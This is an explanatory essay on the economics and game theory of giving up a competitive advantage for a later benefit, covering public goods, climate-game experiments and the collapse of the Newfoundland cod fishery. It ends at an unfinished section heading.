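# Giving up a competitive advantage for a long-term benefit: historical successes and failures, COVID-19 vaccines, and the prospects for AI

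## What it means to act against one's competitive interest for a later benefit

Competitors would often all benefit later if they all helped to preserve something, such as a fish stock or the ozone layer, but each gains more now by leaving that to the others. Social scientists call this a collective action problem. Fishing fleets off Newfoundland took northern cod until the stock collapsed around 1990, but four nations that hunted fur seals in the North Pacific agreed in 1911 to stop killing them at sea, and the herds grew back. In both cases the animals belonged to nobody until they were caught, so whatever one hunter spared, another could take.

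Most of the explanation lies in what each party stood to gain or lose by holding back. Good character is an unlikely explanation, since the sealing nations were in the business for money too. Economists and game theorists have fairly exact terms for these gains and losses.

### Public goods and free riders

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) defined a public good as one that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a group once any member consumes it. Whether a good is public therefore depends on the group. Olson's example is a parade, which is a public good for people whose windows overlook the route but a private good for those who have to buy a seat in the stands. A free rider is someone who enjoys a public good without paying for it.

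Many economists add a further condition, that one person's use leaves as much for everyone else, as with national defence. Fish stocks don't meet this condition because every cod one boat catches leaves one fewer for the others, so economists call fisheries, forests and groundwater common-pool resources. Olson did not require the condition, and it matters less for the study of restraint than the problem of exclusion, since a fleet that stays in port cannot stop other boats from catching the fish it spared.

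### Temptation and doubt: two games

Suppose two fleets, A and B, share a fishing ground, and each can hold back or fish hard. The numbers below are payoffs, with A's listed first.

| | B holds back | B fishes hard |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A fishes hard | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A gets 5 by fishing hard and 3 by holding back. If B fishes hard, A gets 1 by fishing hard and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by fishing hard whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both fish hard and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. When the players are countries, there is no government above them to make them hold back. The economist Scott Barrett (1999) wrote that in the single-round game "decentralization is fatal to the collective good".

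The stag hunt, named after a story in Rousseau, looks similar but works differently. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can leave his post and catch a hare alone.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Here A gains nothing by cheating a partner who cooperates, because 4 is more than 3, but he may still hunt hare if he doubts B. If A thinks B will stay at his post with probability p, hunting stag is worth 4p on average and the hare is worth a certain 3, so A should hunt stag when p is at least 0.75. In the prisoner's dilemma, if p is the probability that the other player holds back, holding back is worth 3p on average and fishing hard is worth 1 + 4p. Since 1 + 4p is larger at every value of p, fishing hard is the better choice however much one player trusts the other.

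These two problems need different remedies. Hunters who doubt each other need assurance, which may come from a public pledge, a visible first move or an inspector. In the prisoner's dilemma, a pledge achieves little on its own and can even do harm, because if A comes to believe B's promise, A's gain from fishing hard rises from 1 to 2. Somebody has to change the payoffs, for example with a side payment. If an outsider pays each fleet more than 2 for holding back, holding back becomes the better choice whatever the other fleet does.

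Penalties can work less directly. Suppose trade restrictions take 3 from a fleet that fishes hard while the other holds back, reducing its payoff in the first table from 5 to 2. Now each fleet prefers to hold back if the other does (3 against 2) and to fish hard if the other does (1 against 0). The penalty has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which a fleet does better by holding back if it is more than 50% confident that the other will. *Earth stewardship*, a paper on environmental policy and social norms, describes the same change. Its example is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy ozone, whose parties threatened to restrict trade with countries outside it.

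### When the same rivals meet again

Rivals usually meet more than once, and the prospect of meeting again can deter defection as a penalty would. The prisoner's dilemma has four payoffs: T, the temptation to defect on a cooperator (5 in the table); R, the reward for mutual cooperation (3); P, the punishment for mutual defection (1); and S, the payoff to a lone cooperator (0). Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good.

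A player who always cooperates then collects R in every round, which is worth R + wR + w²R + …, or R/(1 − w). A player who defects collects T once and P ever after, which is worth T + wP/(1 − w). Cooperation pays at least as well when

R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w),

and multiplying both sides by 1 − w and rearranging gives

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At that weight, a cooperator's stream of payoffs and a defector's are both worth 6. At a weight of 0.9, the cooperator's is worth 30 and the defector's 14.

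A larger payoff for defecting raises the threshold: if T is 9, the players need a weight of at least 0.75. Slow detection also raises it. If the other side takes two rounds instead of one to notice the cheating, the defector collects T twice, and w² replaces w in the condition. With the original T, the threshold is then about 0.71. This is why verification, or checking that the other parties keep an agreement, matters even when all of them want it to last. When the condition holds, the agreement can be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it even though no higher authority forces them to.

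The result has limits that matter for real rivals. It shows that cooperation can last, not that it will start, since two players who expect each other to defect will keep defecting. It also fails if both players know which round is the last. Neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, so cooperating in the round before gains them nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Finally, it assumes that defecting in one round doesn't improve a player's position in the next. A competitor who can win a lasting lead with a single defection has much less to fear from later punishment, and the threshold of 0.5 is far too low in that case.

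### What a late benefit is worth now

The weight w depends partly on how likely the rivals are to meet again and partly on discounting, which means counting a later benefit as worth less than a present one. At a yearly discount rate r, a sum X due in t years is worth X/(1 + r)^t today. A benefit of 100 in 50 years is worth about 23 now at 3 per cent, and about 3 at 7 per cent. Two parties who use these different rates can agree on every fact about a fishery or the climate and still differ about sevenfold on how much to give up for that benefit.

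Discounting also determines how soon a penalty must follow cheating to deter it. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the weight on the next round falls to 0.5, the threshold in the example, when rounds are about 23 years apart; at 7 per cent, it does so when they are about 10 years apart. Restraint can therefore hold even when its benefit is very remote, provided that each party loses something soon after it cheats. When both the benefit and the penalty are decades away, the parties have little self-interested reason for restraint.

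This idea is much older than the algebra used to model it. Olson quoted David Hume on the human tendency to "prefer whatever is present to the distant and remote", and on two neighbours who can agree to drain a meadow because each sees that the project fails at once if he shirks. Hume thought a thousand neighbours would never drain it, since each would look for a pretext to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. In *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation*, the political theorist Michael Taylor argued that Thomas Hobbes in effect analysed a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, while Hume allowed for time, discounting and the number of people involved.

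### Large groups, pastures and the people who manage them

Olson made group size central to his theory. He argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act on a shared interest, even if they agree unanimously about the goal and how to reach it, unless somebody coerces them or offers each a separate benefit for contributing. This contradicted the common assumption that people with a shared interest will act on it. He compared such a group to a competitive market, where all firms want a higher price but each wants the others to make the output cuts needed to raise it. He also pointed out that no major modern state has managed to support itself through voluntary contributions, despite the strength of patriotic feeling.

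Olson considered the objection that a member might keep contributing for fear that others would quit if he did. He replied that they would do so only if they noticed, and that in a large organisation one missing subscription doesn't change anyone's burden enough to be noticeable. The repeated game above fails in large groups for much the same reason, since a threat to retaliate works only if somebody sees the offence.

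Small groups can do better, because a member will supply some of the good alone if his share of the group's gain exceeds the whole cost. If a good costs 20 and is worth 100 to the group, four equal members would each gain 25, so any of them would buy it alone. Ten equal members would each gain only 10, so none would. But if one of the ten would get 30 of the 100, that member will buy it and the other nine can free ride. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and thought it could help explain why large countries seem to pay a disproportionate share of the costs of the United Nations and NATO. Even then, the group usually gets too little of the good, because the buyer stops when a little more would cost him more than he would gain, without counting what the others would gain.

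The biologist Garrett Hardin gave the most famous illustration of the problem in his 1968 essay on the tragedy of the commons. Herdsmen share a pasture, and one who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing. If the animal brings in 10 and does damage of 15, and ten herdsmen share the damage equally, its owner comes out 8.5 ahead. If all ten add an animal, each gains 10 and loses 15, ending up 5 worse off. In a later encyclopedia entry, Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin described how restraint breaks down among people who began with good intentions. One selfish user gains a "competitive advantage" over the rest, and some of the others, seeing that they are losing out, start to grab what they can. By then he was applying the idea to an "unmanaged" commons, and he noted that some English pastures had survived because custom limited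 how many animals each herdsman could graze.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent her career studying how users come to manage a commons. She wrote that Olson's argument had become known as the "zero contribution thesis", and her evidence counted against treating it as a law. In laboratory games, isolated and anonymous players overused a shared resource, as the theory predicts. When the experimenters let them talk, they took less and earned more, although talking did not change the payoffs and standard game theory predicted it would have no effect. In the field, she studied water companies, city utilities and oil companies on the Californian coast that had pumped so much water from a groundwater basin that seawater seeped in. They met monthly in a water association, fought in court, and asked the legislature for a special district to refill the basin. Studies of irrigation in Nepal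 and of forests in many countries also did not support the presumption that governments always look after such resources better than their users do.

Olson allowed for cases like these by excepting small groups and groups with "some other special device". The field evidence also shows that users can create such a device themselves. This finding is less certain to apply to rivals who cannot watch each other, or who expect to be out of the business before the resource recovers.

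### Whether one success, or one failure, decides the outcome

So far, each contribution has added to the total. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways. If three countries make efforts of 2, 5 and 8, adding them gives a supply of 15. Under a weakest-link rule the supply is the minimum, 2, and under a best-shot rule it is the maximum, 8. Kovenock and Roberson relate his example of the weakest link, a circular island where each resident builds a stretch of the dike and the lowest stretch determines everyone's flood protection.

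The rule affects how strongly people are tempted to leave the work to others. Nobody on the island can do this, because a neighbour's dike can't make up for a gap in one's own, so the residents are in something close to a stag hunt. When a single success is enough, everyone can hope that someone else will provide it. Hirshleifer showed that under-provision therefore tends to be milder for weakest-link goods than for goods that depend on the sum of everyone's contributions, and worse for best-shot goods. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the three rules on subjects who chose in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed the prediction.

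Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, about goods that benefit all countries, sorts international problems the same way. Anomaly's (2009) review of the same title describes Barrett's examples. Deflecting an asteroid takes a single best effort. Eradicating polio depends on the weakest link, because the disease survives if one country fails to stamp it out. Protecting the ozone layer and slowing climate change depend on countries' combined effort, so the large emitters matter and Monaco is too small to.

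Barrett is more hopeful about single best efforts than Hirshleifer's result might suggest. If one country gains more from deflecting the asteroid than the job costs, it has reason to act alone, like Olson's member with 30 of the 100. Its leaders may still wait if they see that another country could do it, and Anomaly expects some under-supply for that reason. With weakest-link goods, one party that can't contribute ruins the result for everyone, however willing the others are, so the willing parties have a selfish reason to help it.

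Restraint can fall under more than one of these rules. A fish stock can usually survive one small cheat because its survival depends on the total catch. If the aim is for nobody to do a certain thing, any one party can defeat it by defecting. Whether competition helps or harms also depends on the rule. In a race to deplete a fishery, more effort leaves everyone worse off, but when something need only be found once, several competing searches may improve the odds for all.

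### Five questions for every case

Many episodes pass for self-denial that cost the actor nothing, or that the actor had no choice about. Five questions help to sort them.

1. Was a gain within reach? Giving up a product that would have failed anyway is no sacrifice. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*, which treats the ozone treaty as a success, also reports that the calculated benefits of acting exceeded the costs for most countries, and even justified influential states in acting alone. For them the treaty was closer to a sound investment than to a sacrifice.
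2. Did the actor know it? A firm that overlooked an opportunity did not decline it.
3. Could a rival take it? A sole owner who leaves fish in his pond will find them there next year. A fleet on open water may not.
4. Did the benefit come later, or to others? If it came to the actor at once, ordinary self-interest explains the choice.
5. Was the actor compelled or paid? A law, a penalty or a side payment may account for the whole of the behaviour.

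Costly restraint in the full sense means that the actor knowingly gave up a gain that a rival could take, for a benefit that came later or to others, without being compelled or paid. Few cases will fully meet all of these conditions, which are often matters of degree. For example, the threat of a law can put pressure on a firm years before the law passes.

Actors who were compelled or paid still belong in the comparison, because how someone managed to change their payoffs is often the most useful part of the story. Canada and Japan gave up sealing at sea in return for a share of the skins taken on land. In the ozone treaty, as Anomaly describes it, trade sanctions on outsiders took effect once a quorum of countries had signed, which addressed both the temptation to free-ride and the fear of acting alone. But changing the payoffs is itself a burden that everyone who wants the agreement would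 rather leave to someone else. Someone has to pay for the inspectors, lose trade by imposing the sanctions or put up the side payment. Olson observed that a producer who would not cut his own output to raise his industry's price has no better reason to give time and money to a lobby that seeks the same result from the government.

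## How delay and uncertainty weaken cooperation in experiments

Researchers test ideas about collective action by having volunteers play games for real money. They can change one feature, such as how late the benefit arrives, and keep everything else the same, which is impossible with a real fishery or treaty. In most of the experiments below, a group has to raise a certain sum or its members risk a loss. Many are framed around climate change, but the structure fits any shared danger that begins at a threshold.

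### A target with a risk attached

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008), students played in groups of six, and each started with €40. In each of ten rounds, every player paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, without talking to the others. If the account held €120 at the end, the players kept whatever money they had left. If it didn't, they risked losing all of it, with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 per cent depending on the group. No group reached the target when the risk was 10 per cent, one in ten did at 50 per cent, and half did at 90 per cent.

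The failures at the two lower risks are weak evidence of selfishness. Each player had €40, and an equal share of the target was €20, so players who reached the target by splitting the cost evenly kept €20 each. If nobody paid, each player would keep an average of €36 at a risk of 10 per cent, €20 at 50 per cent and €4 at 90 per cent. Reaching the target therefore left everyone better off only at the highest risk, and at the lowest the players were better off not paying.

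At a risk of 90 per cent the game resembles a stag hunt. If the other five players have paid €100 between them, the sixth keeps €20 for certain by paying the last €20, but only €4 on average if he pays nothing. Paying his share is the better bet if there is more than a one in nine chance that the others will pay theirs. Half the groups still failed, probably because there are many ways to divide the payments and players prefer different ones. If five players pay €24 each, for example, the sixth can pay nothing and keep his €40. Everyone would like to be the sixth, and if several players hold out for that position, the group can run out of time, because nobody can pay more than €4 a round.

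### Rewards that come later, or go to someone else

*Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues, 2013) kept the groups of six, the €40 and the €120 target. This time the players kept whatever they had not paid in, and each was also due a €45 bonus, with a 90 per cent chance of losing it if the group missed the target. Some groups would get the bonus the next day and others seven weeks later. For a third set of groups, the researchers would spend the bonus on planting oak trees, which would mainly benefit people decades later.

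*People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013), a release from the Max Planck Society, reports that seven of ten groups reached the target when the bonus came the next day, four of ten when it came after seven weeks, and none of eleven when it went to planting trees. Groups paid in an average of €108, €83 and €57 respectively. One of the tree-planting groups paid in €116, according to Jacquet (2013), in *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation*.

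Discounting at ordinary rates can't explain the effect of a seven-week delay. At 7 per cent a year, €45 in seven weeks is worth about €44.60 now, and few people would give up the whole bonus over 40 cents. The players may have disliked any wait at all, doubted that they would collect the money, or expected the others to lose interest. Chance may also have contributed. With ten groups in each condition, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than a third of the time.

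The result for the trees is much firmer, but it combines two changes, because the benefit came later and went to other people. *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (Hurlstone, Price and colleagues) calculates the payoffs for a purely selfish player, using dollars instead of euros. If the players receive the bonus themselves, each ends up with $65 when everyone pays an equal share and about $40 when nobody pays. If the bonus buys trees, those amounts are $20 and $40. For a selfish player this is no longer a stag hunt, since paying leaves him worse off whatever the others do.

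The same team repeated the experiment with 180 people at the University of Western Australia, and the main result held. Nine of ten groups reached the target when playing for a bonus paid the next day, but only two of ten did when playing for trees. Ten more groups played for trees after reading short texts about their own mortality, the helplessness of future generations and the sacrifices of soldiers in the Second World War, and seven of them succeeded. The texts also told readers that they had a responsibility to act on climate change, so some players may have done what they thought the experimenters wanted. Selfish choices became more common over the ten rounds, so it is unclear how long the effect of such an appeal would last.

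### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In all these games the players knew exactly how much they had to raise. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) compared a known threshold with an uncertain one. In the experiment, 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips and another €20 in reserve. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

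Without the €15 loss, this would be a prisoner's dilemma. A cheap chip earns the group 50 cents, but it costs its buyer 10 cents and earns him only 5, so a selfish player would buy none.

The loss changes this. Suppose the other nine players buy 15 chips each, or 135 in all. If the tenth also buys 15, he spends €6, earns €7.50 from the group's 150 chips and finishes with €32.50. If he buys none, he earns €6.75 but loses €15 and finishes with €22.75, so he does better to buy his share. If nobody else buys any, he can't reach 150 alone, and he does best to keep his money and finish with €16. The threshold therefore turns the game into a stag hunt, as a penalty would, without an authority having to impose one.

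Suppose the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely. Each chip beyond the first 100 then lowers the probability of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to its buyer. With the usual 5 cents, he gets back 20 cents for a chip that costs him €1. The ten players together get back €2, so the group does best by buying all 200 chips, but no selfish player wants to buy the expensive ones. Without them the total can't exceed 100, which is too few to prevent the loss, so selfish players stop buying the cheap chips too. The game is a prisoner's dilemma again, because a single player's contribution no longer decides whether he loses his €15.

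The students behaved much as this reasoning predicts. With a threshold of 150, eight of ten groups avoided the loss, and each of the two failures occurred because a single player bought far fewer chips than pledged. When groups knew the threshold but the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, still averaging €15, all ten succeeded. When the threshold was uncertain, all 20 groups suffered the loss. They bought fewer than 80 chips on average, though selfish players would have bought none. They proposed higher targets than the groups that knew the threshold, but most players then bought fewer chips than they had pledged.

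Groups facing a known threshold did better in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment than in Milinski's 2008 experiment. Barrett and Dannenberg consider communication very important, and only their players could exchange pledges, but the payoffs also differed.

### How much uncertainty is too much

In a second paper, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated how much uncertainty cooperation could survive. If the range of possible thresholds is u chips wide, one extra chip within it reduces a player's expected loss by 15/u euros. A €1 chip is then worth buying if

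15/u + 0.05 ≥ 1,

which means that u can be at most about 15.8. They compared ranges on both sides of this line, with ten groups of ten students for each.

| Threshold (chips) | What a €1 chip is worth to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the target | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
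| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six other groups in the second row each had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping the loss, whereas every group in the third row suffered it. The results in the first and last rows match those of 2012 so closely that they probably come from the same sessions, which leaves the middle three rows as the new evidence. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 did not help any group avoid the loss. The new evidence therefore suggests that better science may not improve cooperation until the remaining uncertainty is small enough.

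These students played one round and faced the same uncertainty throughout. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested a more realistic sequence with 240 people in groups of six. Over ten rounds, some groups aimed for a known target of $120, while the others knew only that the target lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups learned that the target lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132.

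Uncertainty again weakened cooperation. Only the narrower warning increased cooperation, and even that did not reliably prevent the loss. The researchers had expected a warning to work less well in a longer game, since a group that has contributed little in the early rounds may not have time to catch up. They also cite earlier evidence that people cooperate more when a threshold is uncertain than when there is no threshold.

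### Unequal players and early losses

Most of these experiments gave every player the same money, but real rivals seldom have equal resources. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which a computer made three players in each group of six pay the maximum for three rounds and let the other three pay nothing, which left them richer. When the players could then choose how much to pay, the richer three still paid much less than the poorer three. Groups succeeded far more often if their members could make pledges, because the richer players could then signal that they would make up the difference.

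Later experiments also found an uneven burden. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, players started with €20 to €60 and did not share the effort fairly. In *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, the poor contributed disproportionately. What Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small doesn't arise here, because no player in the €120 game has enough money to supply the public good alone.

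Early penalties have also had less effect than the theory of repeated games might suggest. In *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, some groups of six faced simulated disasters during the game as well as at the end, and could avoid them by paying enough in time. Many of these groups suffered losses, yet groups facing early disasters reached the final target no more often than groups without them. The losses fell on everyone in the group, including those who had paid, so a penalty aimed at the players who paid too little might work better.

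### Leaving something for the next group

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) introduced a game in which the people who hold back never share in the benefit. Each generation of five players has a pool of 100 units, and each player can take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for the next generation. If they take more, all later generations get nothing. After each generation there is an 80 per cent chance that another will follow.

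When each player decided alone, 68 per cent took no more than a fair share of 10 units. But the pool survived the first generation in only 4 of the 18 games that continued, and no fourth generation received a full pool. A minority who took more was usually enough to empty it, since three players taking 10 units each and two taking 20 each use up 70.

The researchers then had the players vote. Each proposed an amount, and everyone took the median, or middle, of the five proposals. If three players propose 10 and two propose 20, the median is 10, so the group takes 50 and the pool refills. All 20 pools survived in every generation.

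The vote makes such a difference partly because only a majority of the group needs to cooperate. If 68 per cent of people cooperate and groups form at random, all five members will cooperate in about 15 per cent of groups, but at least three will in about 81 per cent. The vote also raised the share of cooperators to 88 per cent, enough for a cooperative majority in almost 99 per cent of groups. Hauser and colleagues attribute the increase to people who want to save the pool but fear that others will take advantage of them. Under the vote everybody takes the same amount, so these people have less to fear.

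Because the median vote does not make restraint profitable, a selfish player would still vote to empty the pool, and a selfish majority would force everyone else to help empty it. The vote also has to bind everyone. When it bound only three of the five players, far fewer pools survived. In simulations based on the players' choices, 84 per cent of pools lasted 15 generations under the full vote, against 1.5 per cent under the partial one. To make up for two unbound players who take 20 units each, the three bound players would have to limit themselves to 3 each.

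In the preprint *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future*, Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues (2026) argue that the main obstacle to cooperating with future generations is conflict among the living, not indifference to those who come later. They used a pool of 60 units that refilled if a generation took no more than 30. When one person decided for the first generation, 97.8 per cent held back. When three people decided at the same time without talking, 69.9 per cent did. The researchers calculated from the average cooperation rates that the pool would last about 4.7 of the five generations with one decision-maker and 1.7 with three. The pool lasted longer in simulations that used the players' actual choices, because some people took much less than their share, making up for those who took more.

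This is good evidence that doubts about contemporaries matter, although a lone player who held back still kept 30 units, compared with 10 for each member of a trio, which may have made it easier to be generous. Who benefits may also matter. The groups in the oak-tree experiment all faced the same conflict among themselves, and most still reached the target when they were to receive the bonus the next day. *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021) also found that people generally left more for the next generation if they had a 50 per cent chance of belonging to it. The exception was when the researchers played recordings of people chatting, which they think made the group seem larger.

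### From students to firms and states

Students who play for an hour with less than €100 at stake are a poor stand-in for a company's board or a government. Some experimenters have recruited other kinds of people. The voting experiment used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, according to Evonomics. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* describes a related field experiment with members of the public in urban and rural Bangladesh. Using these broader samples reduces the concern about relying on students, but doesn't resolve the problem of small stakes.

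The experimenters disagree on whether laboratory games make cooperation look easier or harder than it is. Milinski regards his game as an easy case, since his students understood the problem and had simple rules and a clear goal. He told IPS News that "as groups get larger, cooperation goes down" and that real negotiations are much more complicated. Jacquet points out that her players were anonymous and could neither punish nor reward each other, and thinks they would probably have cooperated more if their reputations had been at stake. Both could be right, since governments are more visible than anonymous students but also have far more to settle.

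Barrett and Dannenberg offer a different defence. They did not tell their students that the game was about climate, and they argue that its logic applies equally to fish stocks, space debris and drug-resistant disease. The 2014 results strengthen their case, since cooperation broke down close to the point the formula predicted. But their players knew the cost of every chip and the exact odds. The formula is hard to apply when the parties disagree about the size of the loss or whether a threshold exists.

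Firms and states also act through people who answer to others. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) had representatives play on behalf of groups that could re-elect them or vote them out. Voters favoured representatives who contributed less and left fairer players to make up the shortfall, so answering to others need not make a negotiator more generous. Outside the laboratory, Hauser and colleagues compared 128 countries and found that the more democratic ones had more sustainable energy policies. That correlation fits their theory but can't show that voting caused the difference.

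In these games, as in the simple repeated prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a player no lasting lead over the others. This is their most serious omission for the study of competitors. A firm can spend what it gains by defecting on winning its rivals' customers, and a state can spend it on weapons, so their fear of being the only one to hold back is likely to be stronger than the students' was.

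## Dividing a stock that regrows: cod, whales and fur seals

Cod, whales and seals replace themselves, so hunters who take only each year's growth can continue indefinitely. The mathematician Colin Clark showed in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (1973) that even a single owner with no rivals may earn the most by killing every animal, so rivalry need not be the cause when a stock collapses.

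### When extinction pays

Suppose a stock would sell for 100 and grows by 4 per cent a year. An owner who takes only the growth earns 4 a year. If he instead catches and sells the whole stock and invests the 100 at 7 per cent, he earns 7 a year. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, an endless income of 4 a year is worth 4/0.07 today, or about 57, so he gains about 43 by wiping the species out. At 3 per cent, the same income is worth about 133, so he does better to keep the animals.

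In practice, growth slows as a population fills its habitat. In the standard model, a stock of size X in a habitat with room for K grows by rX(1 − X/K) a year, where r is the growth rate when animals are very few. Sparing a little more of the stock then adds r(1 − 2X/K) to yearly growth for each unit spared. If catching costs nothing, the owner reduces the stock until this extra growth equals the discount rate d:

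r(1 − 2X/K) = d, which gives X = (K/2)(1 − d/r).

With r at 12 per cent, an owner who discounts at 3 per cent keeps the stock at about 38 per cent of K, and one who discounts at 7 per cent keeps it at about 21 per cent. An owner whose discount rate is as large as r keeps none of it.

The result also requires that the last animals be worth catching. As a stock thins out, boats usually need longer to find each animal, and at some point the search costs more than the catch will fetch. Sinn (1982) found that changing one assumption about harvesting in a well-known model was enough to save even a species with very low growth potential. But *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) showed that if a population can't survive below some minimum size, an owner who starts with a small enough stock does best to wipe it out, however low the discount rate.

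Open access makes matters much worse. Suppose ten equal fleets share a fishery, and one leaves fish worth 100 in the water. If the fish grow by 12 per cent, they will be worth 112 next year, but the fleet can expect to catch only a tenth of them, worth 11.2. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, waiting pays only if that tenth is worth at least 107, so the fish would have to grow by 970 per cent in a year. Rival fleets can therefore ruin a stock that a sole owner would keep. They stop only when fish become too scarce to cover the cost of catching them, and subsidies and better equipment postpone that point.

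### Newfoundland cod: from foreign fleets to Canadian ones

In the century before 1950, boats caught about 250,000 tonnes of northern cod a year off Newfoundland and Labrador, according to *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery, 1992). Then trawlers arrived from Europe that could freeze their catch on board and stay at sea for months. The catch reached about 800,000 tonnes in 1968. Foreign fleets, led by those of Portugal, Spain and the Soviet Union, reported about 690,000 tonnes of that, according to *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels* (Baird, Bishop and Murphy).

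An international commission introduced quotas for the stock in 1973, but set them too high to limit catches. In 1976 the quota was 300,000 tonnes and the fleets could catch only 214,000. Between 1962 and 1977 the harvestable stock shrank by 82 per cent, according to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Cod Moratorium*.

Canada then claimed control of the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast, starting on 1 January 1977, and cut the foreign fleets' share. On average, only 3 to 5 per cent of the cod were outside this limit, so Canada was now nearly the sole owner. It also had good reason to be patient. Baird and colleagues estimate that the stock grew about 2.5-fold between the mid-1970s and 1984, or more than 10 per cent a year, even while it was being fished. Clark's argument for liquidation would therefore not have applied at a discount rate of 7 per cent.

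Canada adopted a fairly cautious rule, which from 1984 was meant to remove about 16 per cent of the fishable stock each year, but its scientists greatly overestimated the number of fish. They estimated the stock from the catch rates of commercial trawlers and from research surveys. The surveys always gave the lower estimate, and the scientists usually settled on a figure midway between the two. But the trawlers' catch rates had more than tripled between 1978 and 1985 partly because the crews were getting better at finding fish. An unusually high survey result in 1986 seemed to confirm the higher estimates. Baird and colleagues, who worked for the fisheries department, later concluded that the stock in 1986 had been only about 60 per cent of the size estimated the following year.

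Companies had borrowed heavily to build boats and processing plants. A government task force predicted in 1982 that Canada's quota would reach 400,000 tonnes by 1987, but it never exceeded 266,000. Small-boat crews near the shore were among the first to doubt the official figures, as their catch fell from 113,000 tonnes in 1982 to 72,000 in 1986.

By January 1989 the scientists had corrected their estimate and advised a quota of 125,000 tonnes, less than half the previous year's. The fisheries minister set it at 235,000, a level that he said would "minimize job losses and maintain the stock close to its present size". The following year, an independent panel under Leslie Harris called for an immediate cut in fishing. The minister refused to reduce the 1990 quota further because of the hardship this would cause. By then the government knew that catches were too high for the stock to rebuild,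 but it chose to protect that year's jobs.

Rivalry also persisted. European boats continued to fish just outside the limit, despite an international moratorium there since 1986. The European Community argued that a ban there made no sense while Canada fished the same stock inside. The Harris panel even raised the idea of sending Canadian boats to join the overfishing outside the limit, to make it less profitable for the Europeans. But Canadian surveillance put the foreign catch there at about 49,000 tonnes in 1991, compared with a Canadian harvest of around 120,000, so most of the fishing would have continued without the foreign boats.

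In 1992 scientists estimated the spawning stock at between 72,000 and 110,000 tonnes, compared with 1.6 million thirty years earlier. On 2 July the government announced a two-year moratorium. About 30,000 people lost their work, according to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador. Emery counts some 19,000 fishermen and plant workers who needed emergency payments of at least $225 a week. At that minimum rate, the payments would total about $220 million a year. Compensating people for a smaller catch in 1989 would also have been expensive, but the government ended up paying them anyway, when there was no fishery left to support them.

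Overfishing may not account for the whole collapse. Another possible cause is a shortage of young cod joining the stock, but Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman, in *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, found no such shortage in six Canadian cod populations, although they would almost certainly have detected an overall drop of 20 per cent. A third is a rise in natural deaths among adults. The model in Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that natural mortality peaked at 2.5 in the early 1990s, a rate that would kill about 92 per cent of the fish in a year. The water was extremely cold then, and capelin, the cod's main prey, had collapsed. If the model is right, the lower quota might not have prevented a severe decline, though it would probably have left more survivors.

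The case for patience after 1977 is stronger. Hakai Magazine describes a model in which careful management from then on could have led to a sustainable catch of around 200,000 tonnes a year. That is about a quarter less than the quotas of the mid-1980s, and boats would have had to catch even less while the stock rebuilt. The reported catch in 2025 was only 28,000 tonnes.

### The reopened cod fishery

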